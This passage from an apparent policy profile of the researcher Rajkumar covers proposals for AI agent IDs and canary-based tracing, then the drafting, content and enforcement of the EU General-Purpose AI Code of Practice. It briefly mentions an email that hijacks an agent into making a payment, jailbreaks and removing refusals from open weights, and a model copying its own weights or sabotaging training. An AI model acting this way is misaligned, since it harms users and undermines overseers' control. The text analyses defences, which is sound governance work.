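| Activity log | The company keeps the messages the agent read and the actions it took | The details came from the email, not from the user | Who sent the email |

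Only monitoring, of the three, could have stopped the payment, but it does not require the company to store anything. Google then offered business customers a service described as having no logging, but in practice it kept logs for 72 hours. A victim who noticed the loss a week later would have been too late. The bank's log would show the payment request but not the email.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the identifier further in *IDs for AI Systems*, on which Rajkumar was sixth of ten authors. They proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system (roughly one chat session), because an attacker can hijack one session while others with the same model behave normally. The ID resembles an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up a particular plane's history. It could link to the system's documentation, past incidents and any agent that created the instance.

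In their example of a telephone scam, one agent creates several others through different companies, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and its user. They concede that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

An ID is useful as evidence only if genuine. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the bank, forge one in a company's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but Chan and colleagues warned investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive, since a false one could incriminate an innocent user.

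### Privacy and power

If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of the agents' activity would reveal much of those people's lives, and a government could demand the records or an attacker could steal them. Even an ID without a name attached could let businesses track an agent across services, much as cookies let them track people across websites. In response, Chan and colleagues argued that the amount of information collected should depend on the risk. Officials might see only totals in most cases, and would need a compelling reason, and perhaps an independent adjudicator's approval, to see records that identify someone.

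The measures could also strengthen the largest companies. Anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave off the ID, so banks and other services might refuse agents without one. People would then have to use agents from approved companies, even if those companies logged too much or served their language badly. Asking cloud companies to watch for unidentified agents would create a similar problem, because a few firms dominate that market and would be monitoring much of society.

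The authors proposed free software that would let anyone add an ID, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Services could require IDs only for high-risk activities, and the law could reduce liability for users who adopt IDs, without shutting out those who don't. Chan and colleagues likewise recommended limited experiments and said that agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

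These answers protect ordinary users better than they catch criminals. The authors acknowledged that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, and a fraudster has little reason to follow them. Requiring IDs for large payments is their most convincing proposal, because banks already check identities for some transactions and the rule would not affect most uses of agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), for which Chan was the contact author, later extended the idea to shared systems for tracing agents, shaping how they interact with one another and repairing the harm they do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without requiring every agent to carry an ID. An investigator places a distinctive piece of content, called a canary, where a suspect agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its own systems for the canary. In tests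 on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and a sturdier kind survived rewording. This method would reduce the need for constant identification, but it depends on the supplier's help and would not obviously work for an agent that someone runs at home.

*Governing AI Agents* (January 2025) still described visibility into agents as limited, although software can record its own actions more fully than a human employee would. After agents in AISI's own cyber test acted against real people, its remedies included real-time monitoring.

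### Statements in his own name

Talks, interviews and articles by Rajkumar alone on government expertise, computing or oversight are hard to find, though some may exist. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile and his Singapore Conference on AI biography list his roles but not his opinions. He proposes no policy in his Cambridge statement of about April 2022, and he mentions public computing in his departure post of August 2024 without arguing for it.

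## Vice-chair for the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Eight weeks after Rajkumar left the British civil service, the European Commission named him as one of the independent experts who would lead the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission had picked the experts after an open call, according to its announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). AISI tested models by agreement with their developers, but the EU had passed the AI Act, which set binding duties for developers that put models on the European market.

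Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model adequately against cyber-attack. It does not specify how many tests to run or how strong the protection must be. As CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, the Act is a product-safety law and relies on harmonised standards, the detailed rules that European standards bodies write. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) presents the Code as a bridge until such standards exist.

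The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. Developers that sign get simpler supervision, because the Commission then concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Thirteen drafters and four groups

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern nearly all general-purpose models. The other three covered only systemic-risk models: Working Group 2 dealt with risk assessment, Working Group 3 with technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 with how companies govern themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British Taskforce, chaired Working Group 3. His vice-chairs were Rajkumar and Daniel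 Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. Anka Reuel, who had led the catalogue of governance problems that Rajkumar co-wrote, was a vice-chair of Working Group 4.

The chairs and vice-chairs decided what went into the text. They wrote three public drafts and a final version, led the meetings of their groups and held workshops with developers. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational help.

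The Commission kept the legally binding decisions. In August 2025 it concluded that the finished Code was an adequate way to comply with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Commission also decides which models the strictest rules cover and whether to punish a developer that breaks them.

Each draft lists all thirteen names. The title page of the final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine from Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. None of these texts credits a clause to one person, so Rajkumar shares responsibility for the rules on mitigation, but the texts do not show which of them he wrote.

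### One model under the rules

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters, another name for its weights. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

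This is 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk. The developer supplies the figures, which an outsider would find hard to check. The table applies the main deadlines to invented dates.

| What happens | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: it learns that the model will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission | 16 March |
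| 16 March: it notifies the Commission | Approve a safety framework | 13 April, and at least two weeks before release |
| 1 October: it releases the model | Give the AI Office a model report | 1 October |
| 10 October: it learns that the model had a part in wrecking a power station's controls | Send a first incident report | 12 October |
| 1 April: the model is still among its most capable | Update the model report | 1 April |

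The company writes its own framework, which sets out when it will run quick tests during training, what levels of danger it recognises, what protections each level requires and who is responsible. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

Next, the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyber-attacks, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

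To analyse each risk, the developer evaluates the model. Its testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In most cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators with similar access. AISI had such access by agreement when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer searches and finds no qualified evaluators, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

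The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Suppose it has set a limit for cyber-attack risk at half the tasks in a demanding test, and the model completes 43 per cent. The developer has to add a safety margin, since its testers may have missed something. With a margin of ten points, the model exceeds the limit, and the developer can't proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Under the chapter, each developer chooses and justifies its own limit and margin, so a lenient developer could pass a model that a stricter one would hold back.

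#### Safety mitigations

Safety mitigations, the first half of Working Group 3's subject, reduce the harm that people can do with a model or that it might do by itself. The developer in the example could remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and release the model to vetted customers first. The chapter lists all of these as options, and the developer chooses which to use.

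The company's safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) or further training. How well they hold up depends heavily on how the company releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, it can update the filter when someone finds a gap. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and train away the refusals, so the company would have to rely more on what it left out of the training data. It has to test the safeguards as well as the model, and consider whether they will still work later.

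#### Security mitigations

Security mitigations are meant to keep the weights from being stolen or leaked before the company publishes them, if it ever does. The company names the attackers it is defending against, which must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, roughly equivalent to a team of ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

The chapter then lists objectives, each with a standard way to meet it, though the company may use another method that achieves the same objective. The standard methods include keeping a register of every copy of the weights, encrypting them, limiting who can enter the data centre and checking the background of staff who could access the weights. The chapter also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage training, so the company has to run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off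 computing environment.

A model is exempt from all the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But downloadable models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so a closed model could become exempt within a year of its release. A newly trained model of the size in the example might be exempt from the start, since better-trained open models may already surpass it.

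#### Reports to the AI Office

In the model report, the developer explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an account of the safeguards and their limits. The AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter one on time.

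Companies have lighter duties for models that are no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gave the example of Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Anthropic would do most of the work on Opus, the most capable, and little more on the other two.

A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. It sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

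### How the mitigation text changed

The first draft would have let a company release a model it had judged too dangerous if a cost-benefit analysis justified doing so. A developer could have argued, for instance, that a model's medical benefits outweighed the help it gave to people planning a poisoning. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed this option, and under the final text a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This made the rule stricter, although the company still defines "acceptable". The drafters didn't mention the removal in their note on the changes to that section.

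The first draft of the Code had three broad categories of safety mitigations. Some respondents wanted more detail, so the second draft listed six methods for companies to consider. The drafters explained that they made none of these compulsory because a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", and that they preferred to require a result. The final version has eight examples and adds the test of whether safeguards hold up under attack.

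Later additions included technology for keeping AI agents safe, such as identification and incident monitoring. Rajkumar's papers with Alan Chan cover a similar subject, but Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, had also worked on one of them.

The first draft included an open question about which security standards should apply. The second required Security Level 3, the third of five levels in a scheme by the American research institute RAND, and set out detailed measures for reaching it. The third draft kept the level compulsory but made the measures illustrative, because respondents had found them too prescriptive. Companies that expected attacks from more capable adversaries also had to aim for Level 4.

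The final text doesn't require any RAND level. A company sets its own security goal and need only report how far its measures match RAND's or similar guidance. This is looser than the third draft at the top end, since a company that expects state spies has to plan for them but has no named standard to meet. The final text is firmer at the lower end because it describes the minimum attacker in some detail and restores most of the second draft's measures as defaults, which a company must justify departing from.

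### Objections

Meta, which refused to sign, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The criticism has some merit, since Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model but does not mention outside evaluators, risk committees or staff surveys, all of which appear in the chapter. The drafters held that they were setting out one way to comply, which companies could decline. They also made several of the details optional, including the surveys.

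The drafters repeatedly made concessions on the code's burden. The third draft removed all of the second draft's numerical targets, such as using at least three kinds of monitoring after release for 75 per cent of the gravest risks. The drafters also dropped a requirement to plan incident responses in advance, after respondents pointed out how complex real incidents are, and allowed small companies to write less detailed reports.

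Their main defence was that few companies would have to do any of this. The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter issued a joint statement with the final text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had assumed throughout that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them far behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, use measures other than computing power, or let developers contest the presumption quickly. According to the FAR.AI talk, chairs had publicly suggested 10^26. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall below that threshold.

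Civil society groups thought the rules were too weak or too narrow. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, found "critical omissions" in the first draft. That draft required companies to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the final version only includes it among the examples companies draw on when looking for risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

The drafters could reply that the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, a point they stressed in the joint statement. They could also say that a biased hiring tool can be built without a frontier model. This is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves each company to decide whether discrimination by its own model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk, and a company has an interest in deciding that it is not.

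Whistleblower protection also became weaker. It was a separate commitment in the first two drafts, but the final text lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The drafters acknowledged in their statement that current legal protections were limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own confidential channel for reports.

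### Signatures and enforcement

By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. Meta did not sign any of the Code. The Act still applies to any model that Meta or the Chinese developers that didn't sign put on the European market.

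The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not these powers.

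Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters gave as their examples of systemic-risk models. The extra year makes little practical difference because newer models, which do not get it, have replaced them at the frontier.

The Commission needs the right staff to use its powers well. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. All nine, including Rajkumar, who had helped to build AISI, held it up as the example to follow. AISI had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, paying much more than usual for government and hiring fast, though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They also wanted a unit to follow developments at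 the frontier, because AI Office staff were busy with urgent deadlines and nobody had that job.

In August 2025 METR (2025), the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the chapter, which any company may copy. The sample shows that a developer could turn the Code into a working document, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act, said at a 2026 summit in India that many companies already complied with parts of the Code on risk mitigation (Digital Watch, *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026). He added that the AI Office needed resources to match the companies'.

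Benifei's remark is weak evidence that the Code had an effect, because several of these companies had safety frameworks before it existed. The best evidence would be in the model reports, where a company has to describe its safeguards and explain its decision to release the model. Companies must give the full reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
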